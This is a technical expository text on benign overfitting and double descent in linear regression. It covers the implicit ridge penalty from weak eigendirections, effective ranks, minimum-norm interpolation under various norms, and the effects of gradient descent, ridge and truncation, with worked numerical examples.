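When all features vary equally, a model far beyond the threshold adds little variance only because its predictions shrink towards zero, which also loses most of the signal. Real data usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If the signal lies in the high-variance directions and there are very many low-variance ones, the pseudoinverse solution can fit noisy targets exactly and still predict almost as well as β*. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) work out when this benign overfitting occurs in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*.

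### How weak directions absorb noise

Suppose there are 100 training examples and 10,005 independent features with mean zero. Five features have a variance of 1, and the other 10,000 have a variance of 0.001.

The weak part of each example consists of its 10,000 weak features. Its squared length averages 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 and hardly differs from one example to the next. The dot product of the weak parts of two different examples averages zero, and its typical size is √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1. This is small compared with 10, so the weak parts are nearly at right angles.

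If the noise in one training target is 1, we can fit it by adding a tenth of that example's weak part to the coefficients. This raises the prediction for that example by 1 but changes the prediction for any other example by only about 0.01. If the noise has variance σ², fitting it this way in all 100 examples adds about 100 × 0.01² × σ² = 0.01σ² to the average squared error on new examples.

So there is an almost harmless way to fit the noise. The pseudoinverse comes close to it because it prefers short coefficient vectors.

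### The tail as a ridge penalty

Rotating the axes does not change the pseudoinverse's predictions, so we can let each feature lie along an eigenvector of the population covariance Σ. Its variance is then the eigenvalue μ_i, and we number the features so that μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …. Column i of X is √μ_i z_i, where the n entries of z_i have variance one. If X_S holds the k strongest features and X_W the others, then

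XXᵀ = X_S X_Sᵀ + X_W X_Wᵀ, with X_W X_Wᵀ = Σ_{i>k} μ_i z_i z_iᵀ.

The diagonal entries of the second matrix are the squared lengths of the weak parts, about 10 in the example, and the off-diagonal entries are their dot products, about ±0.1. Many small off-diagonal entries can add up, so we should also check the eigenvalues. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, they lie between about 0.001 × (√10,000 − √100)² = 8.1 and 0.001 × (√10,000 + √100)² = 12.1, so the matrix is close to 10 times the identity.

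Let λ_tail be the sum of the weak eigenvalues, which is 10 here. Replacing X_W X_Wᵀ with λ_tail I in the formula β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y gives the strong coefficients

β̂_S ≈ X_Sᵀ(X_S X_Sᵀ + λ_tail I)⁻¹y = (X_SᵀX_S + λ_tail I)⁻¹X_Sᵀy.

This is ridge regression on the strong features alone, with a penalty of λ_tail that nobody chose. The weak coefficients are

β̂_W ≈ X_Wᵀ(y − X_S β̂_S)/λ_tail,

which fits whatever the ridge regression leaves over, in the way described above.

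In the example, X_SᵀX_S is about 100 times the identity, so the penalty of 10 multiplies the strong coefficients by about 100/110. If all the signal is in the strong features, the fit loses (10/110)², or about 0.8%, of the signal's variance. With equal feature variances and the same n and p, it would lose 99%. Noise in the five strong coefficients adds about 5 × 100/110² × σ² = 0.04σ² to the prediction variance, and noise absorbed in the tail adds about 0.01σ². The exact fit with 10,005 features therefore does about as well as ordinary least squares on the five strong features alone, which would have a variance of 5/94 × σ² = 0.053σ² but would require knowing which five mattered.

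Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, make this precise for a fit that also has an explicit penalty λ. If the eigenvalues of X_W X_Wᵀ + λI are within a constant factor of one another, then with high probability the two parts of the error are at most constant multiples of

- bias: Σ_{i>k} μ_i β*_i² + ((λ + λ_tail)/n)² Σ_{i≤k} β*_i²/μ_i
- variance: σ²(k/n + n Σ_{i>k} μ_i² / (λ + λ_tail)²).

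These bounds depend on the explicit penalty only through its sum with λ_tail. If the tail already shrinks the strong coefficients too much, the best explicit penalty can be negative. The first term of the bias is the variance of any signal in the weak directions, and all of it becomes error. The weak directions can absorb noise without harming predictions only because the fit recovers no signal from them.

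### Two effective ranks

How many weak directions are enough? Bartlett and colleagues measure the tail beyond the first k eigenvalues in two ways:

- r_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i) / μ_{k+1}, the tail sum divided by the largest eigenvalue in the tail
- R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} μ_i², the squared tail sum divided by the sum of squares.

Both are called effective ranks because both equal the number of tail directions when the tail eigenvalues are equal. Otherwise r_k is smaller than R_k, and R_k is at most r_k². Suppose the tail eigenvalues sum to 10, with half of that sum from 100 eigenvalues of 0.05 and half from 5,000 eigenvalues of 0.001. Then r_k is 10/0.05 = 200 and R_k is about 392, although the tail has 5,100 directions.

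The first rank, r_k, determines whether the tail behaves like a ridge penalty. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if r_k is at least bn, for a suitable constant b, all the eigenvalues of the tail matrix are very likely to be within a constant factor of the tail sum. They define k* as the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn. The fit really estimates coefficients only in the k* strongest directions.

The second rank, R_k, measures how much the absorbed noise affects predictions. The coefficient for a weak feature is roughly proportional to the square root of its variance μ_i, so the feature contributes an amount proportional to μ_i² to the squared error. Adding these contributions gives about σ²n/R_k.

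Their theorem has two cases. If k* is at least some constant fraction of n, the average excess error is at least a constant times σ², however favourable the signal. Otherwise, the part of the error caused by noise is, up to constant factors,

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

For the data with five eigenvalues of 1 and 10,000 of 0.001, the ranks r₀ to r₄ fall from 15 to 11, and then r₅ jumps to 10/0.001 = 10,000. With n = 100, k* is therefore 5 for any b above 0.15 and up to 100. R₅ is also 10,000, and the expression in brackets is

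5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.05 + 0.01.

The theorem does not give the values of the constants, so we cannot tell from it whether the error is 0.06σ² or several times as large. The direct calculation above gave about 0.05σ². The theorem's bound on the lost signal is much looser. It is proportional to √(r₀/n), which is 0.39 here, whereas the factor ((λ + λ_tail)/n)² in Tsigler and Bartlett's later bound is 0.01.

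The theorem also assumes that the features are independent in the eigenvector basis of Σ, that the tails of the features and the noise are not much heavier than a normal distribution's, and that the noise has mean zero at every input. The last condition excludes nonzero residuals that are determined by the input.

### Which eigenvalue patterns are benign

With the largest eigenvalue scaled to 1, Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariances benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all approach zero as n grows. The total variance must be small compared with n, so that the implicit penalty does not wipe out the signal, but the tail must still be long and flat enough to absorb the noise.

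If the data have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed covariance, very few patterns satisfy both demands. Suppose that the eigenvalues are

μ_k = 1 / (k^a · ln^c(k + 1)).

Overfitting is then benign only if a = 1 and c > 1. If a is greater than 1, r_k is roughly k/(a − 1), so it reaches bn only when k is proportional to n, and k*/n does not shrink. If a is less than 1, or if a = 1 and c ≤ 1, the eigenvalues sum to infinity. Exponentially decaying eigenvalues are worse, because r_k stays bounded and never reaches bn for large n.

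Even in the benign case, k*/n shrinks only like 1/ln n. Going from a thousand examples to a million would roughly halve the error.

Overfitting can be benign for many more patterns of eigenvalues if the number of dimensions is finite but grows with n. Suppose the eigenvalues decay exponentially, but each of p directions also has a small extra variance ε, as it would if every feature contained independent measurement noise. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total extra variance εp is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. If εp were exponentially small, the number of decaying eigenvalues that stand out above the extra variance would be proportional to n, and the fit would have to estimate all of their coefficients.

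For example, let μ_k = e^(−k) + ε, with n = 1,000, p = 1,000,000 and εp = 10. Up to constants and factors for the signal and noise levels, the bound on the excess error is

(εp + 1)/n + ln(n/(εp))/n + n/p ≈ 0.011 + 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.017.

Bartlett and colleagues regard this finite-dimensional pattern as the typical case of benign overfitting, and the infinite-dimensional one as unusual.

### Many noisy measurements of a few variables

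Hastie and colleagues analyse a model that naturally produces strong and weak directions. The target is a weighted sum of d hidden variables, possibly with noise. We observe only p features, each a different weighted sum of the hidden variables plus its own independent noise. The hidden variables and the feature noise are normal with variance one, each feature's weight vector has length one, and together the features cover all the hidden directions equally.

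The covariance then has d eigenvalues of 1 + p/d and p − d eigenvalues of 1, and β* lies entirely in the d directions with the larger eigenvalue. As p grows, the larger eigenvalue increases and so does the number of eigenvalues equal to 1. Even β* leaves a residual, because the features measure the hidden variables imperfectly. If the signal has variance one, this imperfect measurement contributes d/(d + p) to the residual variance.

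For 20 hidden variables, 400 examples, signal variance one and no noise in the targets, their general formula gives approximately these values:

| Features p | New example's residual | Lost signal | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.038 | 0.0005 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 800 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 40,000 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

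The lowest error below the threshold is about 0.18, at around 190 features. This is about 60 times the error of the largest model in the table. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, the error also fell throughout the overparameterised range and closely matched the formula.

Independent features each bring a separate piece of the signal, but here each new feature is another measurement of the same 20 variables, so the measurement noise averages out. We can see the limit by splitting XXᵀ again. If Z holds the hidden variables for the training examples, then for large p

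XXᵀ ≈ (p/d)(ZZᵀ + d·I).

The predictions therefore approach those of ridge regression on the hidden variables with a penalty of d. With 400 examples and d = 20, that penalty shrinks the coefficients by only about 5%, so the lost signal levels off instead of growing towards 1.

### Alignment between signal and strong directions

The latent-space model puts all of β* in the strong directions. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) varies both how closely β* aligns with a single strong direction and how strong that direction is. The data have variance 1 in every direction except one, the "spike", where the variance is 1 + h. Li and Sonthalia let n and p grow with γ = p/n fixed, and then let γ grow. They call the overfitting benign if the excess error approaches zero, tempered if it approaches a positive constant, and catastrophic if it grows without limit.

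These names come from earlier work on kernel regression, which is least squares with a very large or infinite set of implicit features. According to *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025), exact fits with several common kernels are typically tempered.

If β* has length one and points along the spike, Li and Sonthalia's formula for the excess error simplifies to

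(1 + h)(1 − 1/γ)(γ/(γ + h))² + σ²/(γ − 1).

The factor 1 + h is the variance of the signal, and γ/(γ + h) is the shrinkage caused by the tail's implicit penalty. With γ = 100 and no noise, the formula gives these values:

| Extra variance h | Error when predicting zero | Excess error of the fit | Share of signal variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 97% |
| 100 | 101 | 25 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 0.97 | 0.01% |
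| 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 0.01 | 0.000001% |

As γ grows, overfitting is tempered if h stays fixed, catastrophic if h grows more slowly than γ², tempered again if h grows in proportion to γ², and benign if h grows faster than γ². If β* is at right angles to the spike, the excess error approaches 1 whatever the value of h, so the overfitting is always tempered.

A stronger spike can make overfitting catastrophic before it becomes benign, which Li and Sonthalia find surprising. This effect depends on keeping the length of β* fixed, which makes the signal's variance grow with h. The share of the signal that the fit loses falls steadily as h increases. If we shortened β* to keep the signal variance at 1, the catastrophic range would disappear, and overfitting would be benign whenever h grew faster than γ.

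The same choice affects their finding that alignment can increase the error. For coefficients of fixed length, aligning β* with the spike reduces the error only if h > γ(γ − 2), so h must exceed 80 when γ = 10. Alignment makes the signal larger, and below this threshold the fit does not recover enough of it to compensate.

They also consider targets that depend on the spike and on the background variation with different weights, so that no linear model is exactly right. They never find benign overfitting in this case, but they measure excess error from the noise level, not from the error of the best linear model, β*. For an aligned target and a spike with as much variance as all the other directions together, their formula approaches the squared difference between the two weights. The error of β* exceeds the noise level by the same amount, so the overfitting is still benign compared with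 β*.

### Choosing a different norm

The pseudoinverse gives the exact fit β̂ with the smallest ordinary length, but minimising a different kind of length can give a different exact fit. The ℓ_q norm is (|β₁|^q + … + |β_p|^q)^(1/q). It equals the ordinary length when q = 2 and the sum of absolute values when q = 1. As q grows to infinity, it approaches the largest absolute value, which is called the ℓ_∞ norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) studies these norms partly because some training algorithms tend to find exact fits for which one of them is small. In various settings, for example, the popular algorithm Adam finds the exact fit with the smallest ℓ_∞ norm.

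Most of the algebra behind the pseudoinverse does not carry over to other norms. Kur and Pathak (2026) point out in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* that the solution generally has no closed formula unless the norm comes from an inner product, as the ordinary length does. For other ℓ_q norms, the coefficients are not a linear function of the targets, so we cannot fit the signal and the noise separately and add the results. We also can no longer compute the error from the singular values.

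The division between strong and weak features carries over in many cases. Barzilai and Shamir first fix the strong coefficients and ask how large the weak ones must be to fit the residual. For q > 1 and enough weak features, the smallest possible norm of the weak coefficients is close to a constant times the Euclidean length of the residual, at least when no single entry dominates the residual. Minimising the total norm therefore comes close to choosing the strong coefficients by least squares, provided that fitting the residual adds much more to the norm than the strong coefficients do.

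They derive conditions for k strong features that carry all the signal and m weak features of variance v. With q′ defined by 1/q + 1/q′ = 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n and

v · m^(2/q′) · k^max(2/q − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/q′, 1).

For q = 2 this says that the tail sum must be much smaller than n, and n much smaller than the number of weak features. With 5 strong features, 10,000 weak features of variance 0.001 and n = 100, the limits on n are as follows:

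| Norm | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1.5 | 0.8 | 464 |
| q = 2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| q = ∞ | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The smaller q leaves a wide margin for the signal but a narrower one for absorbing noise. With q = ∞, no n can satisfy both limits. Only the largest coefficient counts towards that norm, so once one coefficient has a given size, all 10,000 weak ones can be equally large at no extra cost, and the fit can use them to reproduce the signal as well as the noise. (The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they do not prove that the ℓ_∞ fit fails here.)

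Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, allow unequal weak variances. For q between 1 and 2, they replace R_k with an effective rank of order

(Σ_{i>k} μ_i^(q′/2))² / Σ_{i>k} μ_i^(q′),

which is R_k when q = 2. Here the features themselves must be independent. With the pseudoinverse we could rotate correlated features to the eigenvectors of Σ without changing any prediction, but rotation changes every other ℓ_q norm.

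At q = 1, the covariance alone does not determine how the fit behaves. Barzilai and Shamir compare two datasets with the same covariance, one with normal features and one whose weak features each take only the values v^(1/2) and −v^(1/2). With more than 2n·2ⁿ of these two-valued features, every possible pattern of signs is likely to occur. The ℓ₁ norm needed to fit a leftover vector then depends only on the vector's largest entry. Minimising that entry lets a few extreme examples determine the strong coefficient, whereas least squares averages the noise over all the examples. For suitable noise and no signal, the excess error is at least σ² ln(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5, a bound that grows with the number of examples n. With normal features, the ℓ₁ fit is benign. The construction needs about 42 million features for 20 examples, so it rules out a general theorem but does not show how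 often the ℓ₁ fit fails in practice.

Even when the ℓ₁ norm works, the error from noise falls slowly as features are added. For equal-variance normal features and a sufficiently sparse β* (one with few non-zero coefficients), Kur and Pathak give an error of about σ²/ln(p/n). With 100 times as many features as examples, that is about 0.22σ². The pseudoinverse would have a variance of only about 0.01σ², but it would lose 99% of the signal. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, say this loss occurs because the ordinary norm cannot exploit structure such as sparsity.

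Minimising an ℓ_q norm with q between 1 and 2 can give a lower error than minimising either the ℓ₁ or the ℓ₂ norm. Adamczak and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Konstantin Donhauser and colleagues for normal features of equal variance, a single non-zero coefficient and p = n². With q slightly above 1, the error is close to σ²/n, up to logarithmic factors, while the ℓ₁ fit has error of order σ²/ln n. Kur and Bizeul prove sharp bounds of this kind for non-normal features, such as those that take only the values 1 and −1.

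## Gradient descent, ridge penalties and truncation

People rarely compute X⁺ to fit a large model. They usually run gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in many small steps, or add a ridge penalty. Both methods lead to X⁺y in the limit, but in practice people stop the descent early or keep the penalty above zero. The fit then differs from X⁺y mainly along the weak modes, which cause the peak.

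### Gradient descent from zero

Starting from some coefficient vector β⁽⁰⁾, gradient descent with step size t repeats the update

β⁽ᵏ⁾ = β⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + tXᵀ(y − Xβ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

Consider the coordinate c = v_i·β along one singular mode. A single step changes it to

(1 − ts_i²)c + ts_i(u_i·y).

The pseudoinverse's coordinate, u_i·y/s_i, stays the same under this rule. The distance from any other value to it is multiplied by 1 − ts_i² at every step. If t is at most 1/s₁², this factor is at least 0 and below 1 for every mode, so all r coordinates converge.

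Each gradient descent step is a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xβ), which is a weighted sum of training examples and so lies in the row space of X. If gradient descent starts from zero, β therefore stays in the row space and has no null-space component. X⁺y is the only least-squares solution in the row space. Hastie and colleagues use this argument to prove that gradient descent converges to X⁺y.

From any other start, gradient descent never changes the part of β⁽⁰⁾ in the null space, and it converges to X⁺y + Πβ⁽⁰⁾. For the equation b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, starting at (2, −1) leads to (3, 1) instead of (1, 2). Both fit the training example, but their predictions for the features (1, 0) are 3 and 1. If gradient descent starts at (5, 0), it stays there because (5, 0) already solves the equation.

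Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, calculate how the starting point affects test error for independent normal features of equal variance. If the part of the start that stays in the null space points in a random direction, it adds its squared length to the average test error. With 40 examples and 100 features, a random start of length 1 leaves 60% of its squared length in the null space, so it adds 0.6. Starting from a good guess at β* can reduce the error, because the signal that the fit loses is then Π(β* − β⁽⁰⁾) instead of Πβ*.

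### The ridge limit

The ridge solution (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy exists for every λ > 0, even when p > n, because XᵀX + λI multiplies each v_i by s_i² + λ and each null-space vector by λ. In singular values it is

β̂ = Σ s_i/(s_i² + λ) · (u_i·y) v_i.

The ridge solution has no component in the null space of X. As λ approaches zero, the factor s_i/(s_i² + λ) approaches 1/s_i for every nonzero singular value s_i of X, so the solution approaches X⁺y. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) give this proof in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*.

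How small λ has to be depends on the weakest mode. If its singular value is 0.1, the square is 0.01, and a penalty of λ = 0.001 leaves the coordinate 9% short of its limit.

### One multiplier per mode

We can write all these fits as β̂ = Σ m_i (u_i·y/s_i) v_i, where the multiplier m_i depends on the method. The last column of the table gives an upper limit on m_i/s_i, the factor by which the fit can amplify a residual.

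| Method | Multiplier m_i | Limit on m_i/s_i |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 1 | none |
| k gradient steps of size t, from zero | 1 − (1 − ts_i²)^k | √(kt) |
| Ridge | s_i²/(s_i² + λ) | 1/(2√λ) |
| Truncation at a cutoff c | 1 if s_i ≥ c, otherwise 0 | 1/c |

Regularisation introduces bias because the fit loses a share 1 − m_i of the signal along v_i, in addition to any signal in the null space. That share is (1 − ts_i²)^k for gradient descent and λ/(s_i² + λ) for ridge. For truncation, it is 1 if s_i is below the cutoff and 0 otherwise.

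In the earlier example, the singular values were 2 and 0.1, the best coefficients were (1, 1), the residual was 0.2 on each of the two training examples, and the new example was at (1, 1). The methods treat the weak mode as follows.

| Method | Multiplier | Contribution of the residual | Lost signal | Total error, both modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | −0.91 | −0.65 |
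| 100 steps, t = 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.44 | −0.78 | −0.24 |
| Truncation, c = 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |

The strong mode hardly notices. Ridge multiplies it by 0.98, and the other methods leave it alone.

The residual and the lost signal partly cancel here, which is luck. If the residual had the opposite sign, they would add up. For a fair comparison we should average over noise, with standard deviation 0.2. If b = v_i·β* is the signal's coefficient along the mode, and new examples have variance one in that direction, the mode's average squared error is

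(1 − m_i)²b² + m_i²σ²/s_i².

For the weak mode this is 4 with the pseudoinverse, 1 with truncation, 0.86 with ridge and 0.80 with 100 gradient steps.

The multiplier that minimises this error is s_i²/(s_i² + σ²/b²), which is the ridge multiplier with λ = σ²/b². In the example, λ is 0.04 and the error is 0.80. The 100 gradient steps do about as well because stopping after k steps resembles ridge with a penalty of 1/(kt), which is also 0.04 here.

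In general, each mode has its own best penalty. But if the features are independent and normal with variance one, the signal has no preferred direction relative to the modes, and b² averages r²/p for all of them, where r is the length of β*. A single penalty, λ = pσ²/r², is then best for every mode. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that this penalty is best whatever the number of examples. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) shows that ridge can also be the best way to shrink the modes when the variances are unequal, provided that the signal is spread evenly over the directions with nonzero variance.

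### The peak under a tuned penalty

With the best penalty, a mode's average squared error is σ²/(s_i² + λ). This is at most σ²/λ = r²/p, the error from ignoring the mode.

When a new example reveals a direction, the pseudoinverse removes a loss of r²/p but adds a variance of σ²/s_i², which may be enormous. Tuned ridge avoids the peak because it makes this trade only to the extent that doing so lowers the test error. Adding an example can't lower any singular value, so Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that the average test error of tuned ridge never rises with n. Their theorem holds for every β* and all finite n and p when the features are independent and normal with equal variance. It also covers penalties larger than the best one, so shrinking too much doesn't bring the peak back.

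A similar result holds for model size. When ridge regression is fitted to a random projection of the inputs onto p dimensions and its penalty is tuned, raising p never increases the average error.

For large n and p with a fixed ratio γ, Hastie and colleagues' formula for the excess error of tuned ridge simplifies to

(r²/2γ) · [√((1 − γ + a)² + 4γa) − (1 − γ + a)], with a = σ²γ/r².

With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, it compares with the pseudoinverse as follows.

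| γ = p/n | Pseudoinverse | Tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.18 |
| 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The penalty matters a great deal near the threshold and very little far from it.

A ridge penalty can also change the best model size. Hastie and colleagues consider a model that omits some relevant features, with the omitted share of the signal shrinking like (1 + γ)⁻² as the model grows. Tuned ridge had its lowest error near γ = 1, where the pseudoinverse does worst, so choosing the model size without a penalty would rule out the sizes that work best with ridge.

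The best penalty depends on σ² and r², which are unknown in practice. A common substitute is leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to all the others and chooses the λ with the smallest average squared error. For equal-variance features and a β* with a random direction, Hastie and colleagues prove that this gives the same limiting error as the best λ. It doesn't require n separate fits. Even for an exact fit, whose training errors are all zero, the error on the left-out example i is

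[(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]_i / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_ii.

For the single equation b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, this is (5/5)/(1/5) = 5, which is correct because a minimum-norm fit to no examples predicts 0 and so leaves a residual of 5.

The guarantees are weaker when features have unequal variances. Nakkiran and colleagues simulated 30 normal features, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1. Tuned ridge again improved steadily with n, although the best penalty now changed with n. They conjectured that tuned ridge improves steadily for normal features with any covariance. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) has results that imply a form of this conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues can guarantee steady improvement with a modified penalty that undoes the unequal variances. This penalty requires the covariance Σ, which one could estimate from examples without targets.

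If the features are not normally distributed, the average error of ridge regression can rise with more data, even with the best choice of λ. In one counterexample, each example has a single non-zero feature. With probability 0.98 it is the first feature, and the target is exactly 1. Otherwise it is the second, and the target is 20 or −20 at random. The lowest achievable average error rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. Ridge must use the same λ for both features, although the first needs almost no shrinkage and the second needs as much as possible.

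### Truncation and sensors in the sea

Principal component regression fits the targets using only the modes of the training features whose singular values s_i exceed a cutoff c. This limits the peak because the fit can't amplify a residual by more than 1/c. When c = σ/b, each mode contributes an error of b² or σ²/s_i², whichever is smaller, which is at most twice its error under the best ridge penalty.

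Truncation chooses modes by their variation, without using the targets, so it discards any signal in the weak modes. Kobak and colleagues note that it nevertheless works well on many real datasets with far more features than examples, which suggests that the signal in such data often lies in the strong modes.

A reduced-order model replaces the full state of a system with a few coefficients, so simulations need much less computation. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, tested regularisation on such a model by reconstructing maps of sea surface temperature, with 44,219 grid points each, from a small number of sensors. They first extracted 100 typical patterns from 1,381 weekly maps, then estimated the strength of each pattern from the sensor readings. Each sensor gives one equation, so n is the number of sensors and p =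 100.

With the pseudoinverse, the error spiked at around 100 sensors. It reached about 10 times the natural variation of the data when an algorithm chose the sensor locations, and more than 100 times when the locations were random. Klishin and colleagues then used a ridge-type penalty that shrinks a pattern more if it usually varies little. With the same random locations, the error fell below half the natural variation after a few sensors and kept falling slowly, with no spike.

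They tried all 16 combinations of sensor placement, estimator, noise or no noise, and real maps or maps built only from the 100 patterns. With noiseless readings of maps built from the patterns, even the pseudoinverse had no spike, and it reconstructed the maps perfectly with 100 or more sensors. The error formula predicts this, since the residual is zero in this case.

Klishin and colleagues found that using as many sensors as patterns, a common practice, is the worst choice. They got lower errors with less computation using fewer sensors and a penalty.

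### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Ridge doesn't always help. Kobak and colleagues used liver gene activity in 64 rats to predict ten clinical measurements, such as blood chemistry. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation clearly favoured a positive penalty. But with all 3,116 genes, the error was lowest at the smallest penalty they tried for five of the ten measurements, and for four others the error near λ = 0 was close to the lowest.

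The built-in penalty from the many weak directions can already be strong enough, or even too strong. If it is too strong, the best λ is negative, which makes the multiplier s_i²/(s_i² + λ) greater than 1 and partly undoes the built-in shrinkage.

In a simulation with 64 examples, the features all had a small positive correlation with one another and equal coefficients, and the signal variance was ten times the noise variance. The best ridge penalty was negative above about 600 features, and at 1,000 features it was −150.

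A rough calculation explains why the best penalty is negative. With 1,000 features, one shared direction has a variance of 101 and carries the whole signal, while the other 999 directions each have a variance of 1 and together act like a ridge penalty of about 999. The noise would justify a penalty of only σ²/b² ≈ 10, so the ideal λ would be near −990. But the error diverges when λ reaches minus the smallest s_i², which is about (√999 − √64)² ≈ 557 here, so the best λ has to stay well above −557.

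*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* derives the same subtraction for d relevant features of equal variance plus very many weak noise features. The best explicit penalty is dσ²/r² − λ_tail, where dσ²/r² is the penalty the relevant features need and λ_tail is the penalty the noise features supply.

Divergence can occur in practice. Kobak and colleagues also predicted the value of a handwritten digit from 2,000 random Fourier features, using 100 training sets of 64 images each. The best penalty was about −80 when they averaged over the 80 sets whose smallest s_i² exceeded 100. That penalty was past the point of divergence for some of the other 20 sets.

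Their theorem also works in the other direction. If we add q random features, each with variance λ/q, and apply the pseudoinverse, the predictions approach those of ridge regression with penalty λ as q grows. In a simulation with 50 real features, about 200 random ones were nearly enough to match ridge. Kobak and colleagues call this an "arguably bizarre but viable regularization strategy".

This is consistent with the results for tuned ridge. Hastie and colleagues show that for large n and p the best penalty is positive whenever β* has no special relation to the strong directions. In their model with 20 hidden variables, where β* lies entirely in the strong directions, the best non-negative penalty tends to zero as p grows, even with noisy targets. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) gives a general theory of the case where the best penalty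 is negative. According to Freeman's summary in *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025), this happens when the signal is strong compared with the noise and well aligned with the strong directions.

Freeman proposes a simpler correction, multiplying the whole minimum-norm solution by a constant c > 1. This inflates all modes equally, whereas a negative penalty inflates the weak modes most. In the earlier example with five strong features and 10,000 weak ones, the built-in penalty multiplied the strong coefficients by 100/110. Setting c = 1.1 restores them but also multiplies the variance of about 0.05σ² by 1.21, so it reduces the expected error if the signal variance is more than about 1.3 times the noise variance.

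Freeman's condition for inflation to help compares two weighted averages of the eigenvalues of Σ. The first weights each direction by its share of the signal's variance, and the second by its share of the features' total variance. With the signal variance scaled to 1, inflation helps if the first average is more than 1 + σ² times the second. The proof also requires a large n and limits on the eigenvalues. If the features have equal variance in every direction, the two averages are equal and the condition fails.

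### Exact fits and nearly exact fits

Stopping early loses part of the signal in the weak modes, and the training error is a poor indicator of how much. Suppose the two-mode example had no residuals, so that the targets were 2 and 0.1. After 100 gradient steps, the largest training error would be only 0.08, but the prediction for the new example would be off by 0.78. The exact fit would predict the new example without error.

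This is a mild form of grokking, in which a model's predictions on new examples improve long after it has fitted its training data almost perfectly. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) study how much these predictions improve as the fit goes from nearly exact to exact. They minimise ‖y − Xβ‖ plus a multiple of a norm of β. Because the first term isn't squared, the solution fits exactly once the penalty's weight falls below a critical value.

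The gain is larger for the ℓ₁ norm than for the ordinary length, and larger when β* has few non-zero coefficients. It is sharpest for the ℓ₁ norm with noiseless data. For a norm constructed as a hybrid of ℓ₁ and ℓ_∞, a small change in a single constant takes the fit from recovering β* perfectly to predicting no better than always guessing zero, while the training error stays essentially zero. The pseudoinverse uses the ordinary length, so we should expect a more gradual improvement from it.

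Starting from a non-zero point can also cause a delay. The part of the starting point in the null space doesn't affect the training error. With a ridge penalty, each gradient descent step multiplies this part by 1 − tλ, so removing it takes on the order of 1/(tλ) steps. When λ is small, this can take far longer than fitting the data. Muscarnera and colleagues use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, to reduce the number of steps to roughly its square root.

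### Can optimisation alone explain the peak?

Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021), in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, argue that studies of the pseudoinverse missed a cause of double descent. When the targets are exactly y = Xβ*, they attribute the whole effect to unfinished gradient descent. They prove that, with high probability, the excess error after k steps is at most

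(1 − ts_r²)^(2k) ‖β* − β⁽⁰⁾‖²

plus a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The smallest non-zero singular value s_r is lowest near p = n, so this bound peaks there. In a simulation with 20 examples and up to 100 features, the measured error peaked as well.

However, a peak in an upper bound doesn't imply a peak in the error. The bound applies the factor of the slowest mode to the whole of β* − β⁽⁰⁾. Without a residual, the exact error in the coefficients is

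β⁽ᵏ⁾ − β* = Σ (1 − ts_i²)^k [v_i·(β⁽⁰⁾ − β*)] v_i + Π(β⁽⁰⁾ − β*).

No factor here exceeds 1, so gradient descent never moves the coefficients further from β* than they were at the start. Unfinished training can leave some error, but it can't produce the large increase in error that residuals cause.

For the simplest data, gradient descent run for a fixed number of steps can't produce a second descent either, because adding features never reduces its average excess error. Suppose the features are independent draws from one symmetric distribution with variance one, and β* − β⁽⁰⁾ has a fixed length. The average excess error is then the square of that length times the average of (1 − ts_i²)^(2k) over all p directions, where each null-space direction counts as 1. Each term is a convex function of s_i², and a standard inequality for such functions implies that leaving out a feature can't increase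 the average.

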